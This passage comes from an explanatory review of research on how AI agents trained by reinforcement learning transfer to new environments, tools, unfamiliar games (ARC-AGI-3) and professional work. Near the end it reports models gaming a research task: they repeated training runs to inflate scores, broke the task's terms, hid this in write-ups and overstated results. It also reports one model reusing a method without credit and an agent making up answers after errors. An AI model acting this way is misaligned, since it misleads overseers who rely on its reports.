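Ordinary training raised success by an average of 24 points on the task types it covered and 15 points on the two it did not. Well over half of the gain carried over, but some of the learning was specific to particular tasks. In ALFWorld, cooling an object differs from heating it mainly in that the agent uses a fridge instead of a microwave. Training raised success by 42 points on heating and only 15 on cooling, although the untrained model did about equally well on both.

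Meta-reinforcement learning trains the agent to learn from its failures. The agent gets up to three attempts at each task, and after a failure it writes a reflection that it can read during the next attempt. Later successes also count toward earlier attempts, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt. If the agent first succeeds on its third attempt, the first attempt gets credit of 0.6², or 0.36. A failed attempt that uncovers something useful can therefore still earn reward.

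Jiang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of runs per update, although theirs took about twice as long to train. The comparison may still favor their method, depending on how many attempts the agents had, which the ALFWorld results table doesn't state. In WebShop, their agent did worse than the best ordinary agent on the first attempt (67.8% against 73.4%) but better within three attempts (89.1% against 75.2%). If the ALFWorld figures also allow three attempts, part of their agent's advantage there depends on being allowed to fail and try again.

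### A new environment

Xi and colleagues also tested each of their agents in the four environments where it had not trained. For the 7B model, the scores were:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
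| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training raised the agent's score by an average of 41.5 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 50.7 points in its training environment and 3.3 in the others.

Results varied widely around the 3.4-point average gain. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 unfamiliar pairings, but more than half of the total gain came from BabyAI, where agents improved by 10.6 points on average. In SearchQA and ALFWorld, training elsewhere lowered scores slightly on average. Xi and colleagues suggest that these two environments are hard to transfer to because they reject invalid actions strictly and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens."

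Training in SearchQA produced the largest gain, raising the WebShop score by 18.5 points, because both environments require the agent to write good search queries. The untrained agent often pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search box, whereas the trained one searched for the key details.

The largest loss also occurred in WebShop, where training in BabyAI cut the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues conclude from reading the runs that the agent came to depend on the list. Dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

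The types of mistake changed too. When GPT-5-mini sorted the failed runs, contradictory behavior, such as forgetting earlier results, made up 4.3% of WebShop errors by agents trained there and 21.9% of errors by agents trained elsewhere. In every setting, over 10% of errors came from agents overconfidently treating the task as finished without checking, much like the agents that ignored contrary evidence in the 95 failed runs.

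Developers can avoid relying on transfer by training agents in the environments they need, and this worked well. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, the 7B model scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. Across all 20 such pairs, the largest loss in the first environment was about nine points. Training on a mixture of all five environments gave similar results. But training in two environments didn't make agents dependable in a third. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, and further training in BabyAI reduced that to 23.0.

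### When training makes agents worse elsewhere

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* found losses where Xi and colleagues had mostly found small gains. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they first prepared two better starting models. One had a little reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other had supervised training on expert runs from SciWorld and on the model's own runs from ALFWorld and WebShop.

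They then trained each starting model further in one environment at a time, repeating each experiment three times. These are the success rates for the model with supervised training:

| Further training in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
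| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. One likely reason for the difference from Xi and colleagues' results is that this model had already learned something about three of the environments, so it had more to forget. That doesn't explain why it also got worse at Sokoban, which its supervised training had not covered.

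The study's most surprising claim is that training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, led to stronger generalization in SciWorld than training in ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld has much more in common with a laboratory. The table shows that both lowered success in SciWorld, from 18.0% to 13.0% after training in Sokoban and to 10.0% after training in ALFWorld. Training in WebShop, which also has little to do with laboratories, lowered it slightly less than Sokoban did.

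Sokoban's advantage over ALFWorld as a training environment also depended on how long the agent trained. The earlier comparison was made when training had raised success by 36 points in Sokoban and 61 in ALFWorld. When Liu and colleagues continued training in Sokoban until the gain reached 68 points, success in SciWorld fell to 9.7%, about the same as after training in ALFWorld. Across the unseen environments as a whole, training in Sokoban still reduced success less than training in ALFWorld did.

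### What makes a good training environment

Liu and colleagues found two properties of the environments that were associated with smaller losses. The first is information richness, or how much text the agent must read at each step. The second is planning complexity, which they estimated from the length of runs, counting each failed run as 50 steps, the maximum.

| Environment | Average characters per observation | Average run length | Rank by how well agents kept their other skills |
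|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two best environments are high on both measures, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld has less to read. But with only four environments and two properties, many other explanations would fit. The planning measure is also weak, because the model failed most tasks in all four environments, so the average mostly reflects the maximum length of those failures. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative, not conclusive.

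The study tested information richness directly by randomizing what the agent saw. In half of the training runs, the researchers added irrelevant details to the observations, such as the color of a wall, without changing the task. Combined success across the unseen environments rose in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33% in relative terms. (The study prints higher percentages for three of them, which don't match its success rates.) This is better evidence than the ranking because only the observations changed. Even so, the extra details mostly reduced the harm that training did in unseen environments, where only one of 15 scores ended up above the starting model's.

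Earlier supervised training helped a model retain the skills it covered. Training in Sokoban cut WebShop success by 56% for the model without supervised training and by 11% for the model with it. But the model with supervised training lost more of its skill in Sokoban, which the supervised data didn't cover. After training in WebShop, its Sokoban success fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model's stayed about level.

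Step-by-step reasoning mattered more in new environments than in familiar ones. When the model without supervised training practiced in ALFWorld, it succeeded there 77% of the time if it acted without reasoning first and 73% if it reasoned. But when the supervised model practiced in ALFWorld without reasoning, its success rate in WebShop was 1.0%, compared with 30.5% when it reasoned. Reasoning helped in unseen environments in six of seven comparisons. An agent that doesn't reason may be learning shortcuts that fit one environment, such as always searching the same cupboard first, though the experiment didn't test for particular shortcuts.

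### Training can narrow what an agent is able to do

Average success can rise in training while the agent loses the ability to solve some tasks at all. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained small models in Sokoban and in FrozenLake, another grid game. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results before and after were:

| Game | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@8 before | Pass@8 after |
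|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.3% | 25.6% | 47.3% | 34.0% |
| FrozenLake | 17.2% | 22.1% | 49.2% | 30.7% |

After training, the agent succeeded more often on a single attempt but was less likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Training made it less like the erratic Agent B and more like Agent A, which always solves the same tasks. This makes further training less likely to uncover new solutions, because an agent can only learn from tasks it sometimes solves.

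The researchers trained and tested these agents in the same games, so the experiment did not test transfer. The games were unfamiliar in that their text was unlike the text in the models' earlier training. Chen and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The symbols of a Sokoban board scored 164, and ALFWorld's ordinary sentences scored 6. In ALFWorld and WebShop, pass@1 and pass@8 rose together.

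The narrowing isn't universal even in unfamiliar games. Pass@8 fell for all four models in FrozenLake, but in Sokoban it fell for two and rose for two. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single run.

Some of the difficulty came from how the game presented the board. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's pass@1 in Sokoban after training from 25.6% to 52.7%. First teaching the model to predict the result of each move, and then starting reinforcement learning, raised pass@1 further to 59.8% and pass@8 to 69.5%. But an agent trained on Sokoban this way was no better at FrozenLake, where it succeeded 15.9% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model.

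### When the tools or the scaffold change

A business often keeps the same tasks but changes its software. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places, by imitation or by reinforcement learning, and then altered the tools. When they replaced the tools' names with random codes, the agent trained by reinforcement learning handled the change better, apparently because it relied more on the tools' descriptions. But when a tool that used to come second had to come first, both agents did much worse, often following the old order even though the instructions stated the new one.

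Both agents also rarely declined impossible tasks. After a fatal error, the agent trained by imitation tended to ignore the error message, while the one trained by reinforcement learning usually acknowledged the error and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, since every training task had a solution and the agent was never rewarded for stopping. Adding impossible tasks to the imitation data raised the refusal rate from almost zero to over 97%, so at least this failure came from a gap in the training that was easy to fix.

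Changing the scaffold has a similar effect. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, using either one scaffold or 18 variants with different instructions, tool formats and ways of handling history. They then tested the models in Claude Code, a commercial scaffold that none of the models had trained with. With GRPO, training on one scaffold raised the average score over three sets of office and coding tasks by about 4 points for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, while training on 18 raised it by about 13 and 9. Much of what the agents learned from training on one scaffold was apparently useful only with that scaffold.

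### Larger models and more environments

Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most were trained in a single environment. Larger models trained in more environments could learn more general skills, and some evidence from 2026 supports this.

Training agents in more environments can improve their performance in others. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from none to almost 2,000 training environments raised the average score on four outside tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, though with only 50 to 85 environments. Training in too few environments may be worse than training in none. In *Agent World Model* (2026), reinforcement learning in 10 environments severely reduced performance on outside tests, while increasing the number to 100 and then 526 improved it. In *EnvScaler*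 (2026), the largest gain came between zero and 20 environments, but that comparison used supervised training, which may explain the difference.

Large models also show broader transfer than the small ones did. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, ran two such experiments. The first, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, to handle customer support for a simulated seller of computer parts. The model's success rate on new tasks at the simulated company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use. The largest gain was on the shop tasks in *τ²-Bench*, which also involve customer service for a retailer.

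In a second, broader experiment, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and other office software. Its success rate on 40 new tasks of the same kind rose from 10.0% to 27.5%, and its scores on five outside benchmarks rose by 2.8 to 9.6 points. Two of those benchmarks consist of programming and command-line work, although the training included no software engineering.

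A plausible reason is that the agent changed how it worked. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, the agent ran a formal test of its work in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%. Checking one's work is useful in both office work and programming, unlike knowing where objects are in ALFWorld.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in these results. The second experiment was a single training run that began by training the model to imitate a different one, Kimi K2.6, so the gains may not come from reinforcement learning. The training also reused some tools from Toolathlon, the outside benchmark with the largest gain. The trained model still failed almost three quarters of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro.

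The studies differ too much to rank precisely, so the table below compares them only roughly. The gain under training conditions is the improvement on new tasks like those in training. For the comparison of easy and hard tasks, it is the improvement on hard tasks after training on hard tasks.

| What changed between training and test | Model | Gain under training conditions | Gain after the change | Share that carried over |
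|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks to hard ones | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 points | 39.7 points | 88% |
| New task types in ALFWorld | Qwen3-4B | 23.8 points | 15.1 points | 63% |
| One company to three outside tests | GLM 4.6 | 11.4 points | 6.2 points | 55% |
| Office work to five outside tests | Qwen3.5-122B | 17.5 points | 5.4 points | 31% |
| One environment to four others | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 points | 3.4 points | 8% |

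A row for Liu and colleagues' agents would show a negative share. The large models differ from Qwen2.5-7B in more than size, because their outside tests of tool use resemble their training more than a simulated home resembles an online shop. Their high shares are therefore weak evidence that scale alone improves transfer, but better evidence that agents learn something general from practice.

Nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can run this kind of comparison on them, because it would require a list of the environments each model trained in and a version of the model without that practice. Still, one result suggests that specific practice matters for strong models. Training at the simulated company raised GLM 4.6's score there by 11.4 points, more than the 7-point gap there between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. The same practice might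 help a leading model less, because its developers may already have trained it on similar work. Without access to the training data, researchers can only give such models tasks that are unlikely to have been in it, such as newly invented games.

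## Playing unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 newly invented video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to test whether AI agents can handle situations they have not prepared for. The leading models at the time scored under 1%, but in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

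OpenAI also reported in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long tasks in ordinary computer software. That score includes partial credit, and Astra probably finished only about a third of the tasks.

### How the games work

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits until the player acts. The first level teaches the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player needs only very general knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and can bounce off each other.

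ARC Prize's two earlier tests used static puzzles, and the organization came to suspect that models had trained on huge numbers of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports one piece of evidence for this: Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colors while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the color code.

To make such preparation harder, ARC Prize published only 25 of the new games. It uses another 55, called semi-private, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. The designers also compared the games with each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

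An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the median for people who finished the level on their first try. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%. ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the human number, which would earn 4%. Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%.

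ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. ARC Prize dropped the games that didn't meet this standard. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month.

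OpenAI thought Sol's score was suspiciously low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to ARC Prize's scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold only about 40 frames.

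OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarizes the model's history when it grows too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup for official scores so that comparisons between companies are fair.

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the version with OpenAI's settings the Provider Adapter. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting.

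| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard scaffold and maximum reasoning. Memory may also explain the odd dip at low effort. A model that can't reason privately might write more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard scaffold keeps.

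Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different scaffolds, and that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in under two months.

The adapter score is probably more relevant to a company deciding whether to use Astra, because any developer can turn on the same settings. But the standard score shows a weakness that could matter in long jobs. The standard scaffold lets the model select which notes to carry forward, and Astra apparently often failed to write down what it would need later.

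Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads in the standard scaffold with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra gets 70.3%. Many smaller or cheaper models still score poorly. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and a DeepSeek model scored 5.8% despite solving 78.1% of the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

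### The case that models can now handle new situations

Astra's 99.9% score implies that it finished every level of 55 games it had presumably never seen, because missing the last level of one game would have lowered the score by about half a point. It scored at least 96.7% in all six adapter runs. Its true failure rate on games like these is probably low, since an agent that fails 5% of them would have only a 6% chance of finishing all 55. But 55 games are too few to show that Astra would succeed on 99.9% of such games.

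In its max-effort adapter run, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it wasn't simply trying everything. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

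The records of Astra's play also suggest that it was learning. It wrote short notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test that let it run code, it played a maze game by writing a program to find routes, then adding rules for combat and a model of the moving guards. It checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress toward generalization. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and he moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier.

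### The case that the games are still one kind of task

ARC Prize also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and in its view they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the system impressive but says the key unknown is how robustly it can model new worlds, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

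OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games. Anyone can study the 25 public games and generate thousands more in the same format, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns about this kind of preparation. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders can't check. If it did, each private game would still have had new rules, but Astra would have been used to working out the rules of small grid games. In experiments with open models, practice usually helped much more with new tasks of the same kind than with tasks in a different environment.

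People can also design much of the method a model uses to play. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a scaffold that has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the scaffold scored about 99% on the public games. The team ran Opus 4.8 first, then used Fable 5 to rerun the games on which Opus scored below 80, and kept the better score for each.

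*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The agents tested guesses in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, so such training can't explain the score, but the procedure was designed for this kind of puzzle.

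Such designs don't always carry over even to other ARC games. In ARC Prize's own tests, a scaffold from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's result is stronger evidence of generalization than results from these designs, because OpenAI's two settings only help the model remember and contain no advice about games.

### The same models in ordinary software

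*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, matching receipts in an email account to bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the agent should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

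The benchmark checks the final result of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. According to the research group Epoch AI, an agent's partial score is the share of checkpoints it passes, while its whole-task score counts only tasks where it passes every checkpoint. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on the subset of tasks that work without internet access.

OpenAI's launch post doesn't include a whole-task score for Astra, but it can be roughly estimated from agents with similar partial scores. The leaderboard site Steel lists an agent from Simular with a partial score of 73.0% and a whole-task score of 28.25%. In Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a run of Claude Opus 5 scored 73.11% and 33.33% on the same two measures. The test versions and settings differ, so Astra's whole-task score could be somewhat higher or lower than a third.

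This table compares four models on both tests, using the standard scaffold for the games. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the *OSWorld 2.0* paper. Snorkel AI, which co-authored the benchmark, ran the computer tasks for Sol and Opus 5.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | OSWorld 2.0, partial | OSWorld 2.0, whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 49.5% | 13.0% |
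| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max effort) | 30.2% | 68% to 78% | 31% to 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 72.6% | Not published |

GPT-5.5 could barely play the games, yet it earned half the credit on the computer tasks. From Sol to Astra, the game score rose by 55 points, while OpenAI reports a rise of only 7 points, from 65.7% to 72.6%, on the same offline subset of OSWorld 2.0. The two scales aren't equivalent, and the game score can rise sharply once a model understands the rules well enough to finish levels efficiently. Still, getting much better at unfamiliar games evidently did not make Astra much better at long computer tasks.

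### Why the results differ

A game signals when a level is complete, so a player who sees no signal knows to keep looking, and can undo a move or restart the level. An expense system, by contrast, may accept a claim with the wrong account code, so the agent has to think to check the code. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper found that agents often skip such checks. The models in its analysis spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

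The information an agent needs is also harder to find in office work. A game contains everything needed to solve it, but the expense claim depends on documents in several places and on company rules that the request doesn't mention. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading something else, and a later message changed the budget and the allowed suppliers. Agents often kept working from the old information.

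Agents also have trouble with timing and vision, which ARC-AGI-3 avoids by giving models each frame as text and waiting for their move. On a hotel booking page in OSWorld 2.0, a pop-up kept moving, so its close button was somewhere else by the time the agent clicked. This is one reason some tasks that are quick for people are hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy, though these percentages may be based on as few as nine tasks.

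Strict grading explains part of the low whole-task scores. An agent with an independent 96% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would finish only 33% of tasks, but its partial score would be 96%, far above what any of these agents achieved. In its best run, Opus 5 finished 44% of tasks and earned about 60% of the credit on the ones it failed, which suggests that its mistakes were larger than an occasional slip.

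Most of the detailed evidence on these mistakes comes from models older than Astra. OpenAI says Astra is better at following changed instructions and asking useful questions, so it may fail for somewhat different reasons. OSWorld 2.0 also doesn't show how often an ordinary office worker would pass every checkpoint.

Even so, the comparison makes it hard to blame failures in ordinary software on poor generalization alone. Astra does better in newly invented games, where the goal stays fixed and success is obvious, than with email, spreadsheets and web forms, which are much more familiar to language models. In office work, the agent may struggle to keep track of many requirements and notice when it has missed one, which is closer to unreliability. Or its training may have covered discovering rules in games better than finishing messy office work, which would fit Sutskever's explanation of why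 models do better on tests than in useful work.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by changing one feature of the games at a time, for example by hiding the signal that a level is complete or changing the goal halfway through. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will instead focus on tasks that require inventing new ideas.

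## Professional work that no program can grade: tests by Epoch AI and METR

Players of ARC-AGI-3 can see when they have finished a level, but much paid work offers no such signal, because no program can decide whether a chart conveys its point or a research plan is worth carrying out. In late 2026, Epoch AI and METR tested leading models on such work and had their own staff judge the results. On Epoch's tasks, no model produced work that Epoch would have accepted from an employee, although the best one met about four fifths of the requirements.

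### How grading affects what agents learn

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Programs can easily score code and mathematics, and Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article credits reinforcement learning with much of the progress in both. The method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Developers can have people or other models grade such work, but people are slow and models make mistakes.

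Agents therefore get much of their practice on checkable work, and companies then give them work that no program can check. How well they do it depends partly on generalization, as it did when researchers trained an agent in a simulated home and tested it in an online shop. But worse performance on uncheckable work doesn't prove that agents generalize poorly, because that work may be harder.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures rely mostly on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models no tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent training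 has not focused on this setup. WeirdML is also scored by a program, so if Epoch is right, fast progress requires training on similar tasks as well as automatic scoring. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects, then graded the work both with the projects' automatic tests and by hand. The model's code passed the tests about 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed by hand was ready to use as submitted. Common problems were missing tests, poor formatting and code that was hard to maintain. Task difficulty can't explain the difference, because only the grading changed. The model is old and the sample is small, but automatic tests still leave out much of what a colleague would want from code.

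### Epoch's tasks and how its staff graded them

In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI. The AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch then built the Epoch Automation Reports, a larger collection of tasks that its staff do regularly.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

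Epoch graded the work with a rubric listing the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A model's score is the share of those requirements it met. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task to the model.

Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

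The table also includes the October leaders reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The index score for Fable 5.2 comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

| Model | Round | Benchmark index | Share of Epoch's requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | about 82% |
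| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Between the two rounds, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both improved on benchmarks, but only Anthropic's improved on Epoch's tasks. This suggests that benchmark gains don't carry over to professional work at a fixed rate, and that benchmark scores could mislead a company choosing a model.

The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on so few tasks. If the set has 11 tasks, as it did in October, Fable could get its whole 17-point lead by scoring 47 points higher on four of them and the same on the rest.

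Another test of professional work ranked the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, gave models 206 difficult tasks in fields such as law, finance, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The difference is only about six tasks, and safety filters that block some requests lowered both scores. Neither test is good evidence that one of these models is generally better at professional work.

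### What a score of 65% means

A model that meets 65% of the requirements may not be 65% of the way to doing the job because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it may have met the easier ones and missed the harder ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or revised the leading models' work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

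But an employer can accept work that falls short of its standard for employees. In the November round, two Claude models analyzed a data center at a contractor's level. If Epoch would pay a contractor for work of that quality, the models' work has value even though it failed the stricter test. A draft that needs corrections can also be useful if correcting it takes less time than starting from scratch.

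The finding that no model passed any task also depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready, however much work they have already taken over.

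Epoch began using the model for charts when it succeeded "most of the time", far below the 99.9% that Rabanser and colleagues consider necessary for unsupervised work with high stakes. A person can presumably spot a bad chart quickly and ask for another.

### Which mistakes recur

Hong found that models working on the research tasks repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

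One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes in October was to misinterpret the results of its own experiment. While running a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the limit on the length of their responses too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A simple check of the empty responses would probably have revealed the problem.

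*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, another Epoch project, which looked more closely at whether models can come up with new ideas. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a human-written paper that neither model had seen.

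On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch excluded gains that came from breaking the task's terms and accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance variation. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only briefly in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups presented methods that did little as important and new. A program could calculate the scores, but people had to read the transcripts to learn how far to trust the scores.

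Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. Newer models had probably encountered the SDPO paper in training, so they didn't need to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging where its method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper itself, and the model still did not match the original result.

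Astra did test and correct its guesses in ARC-AGI-3, but there the game responded to every move. When Astra misreads an experiment, it gets no such feedback unless it looks for another explanation.

### METR's judgment tests

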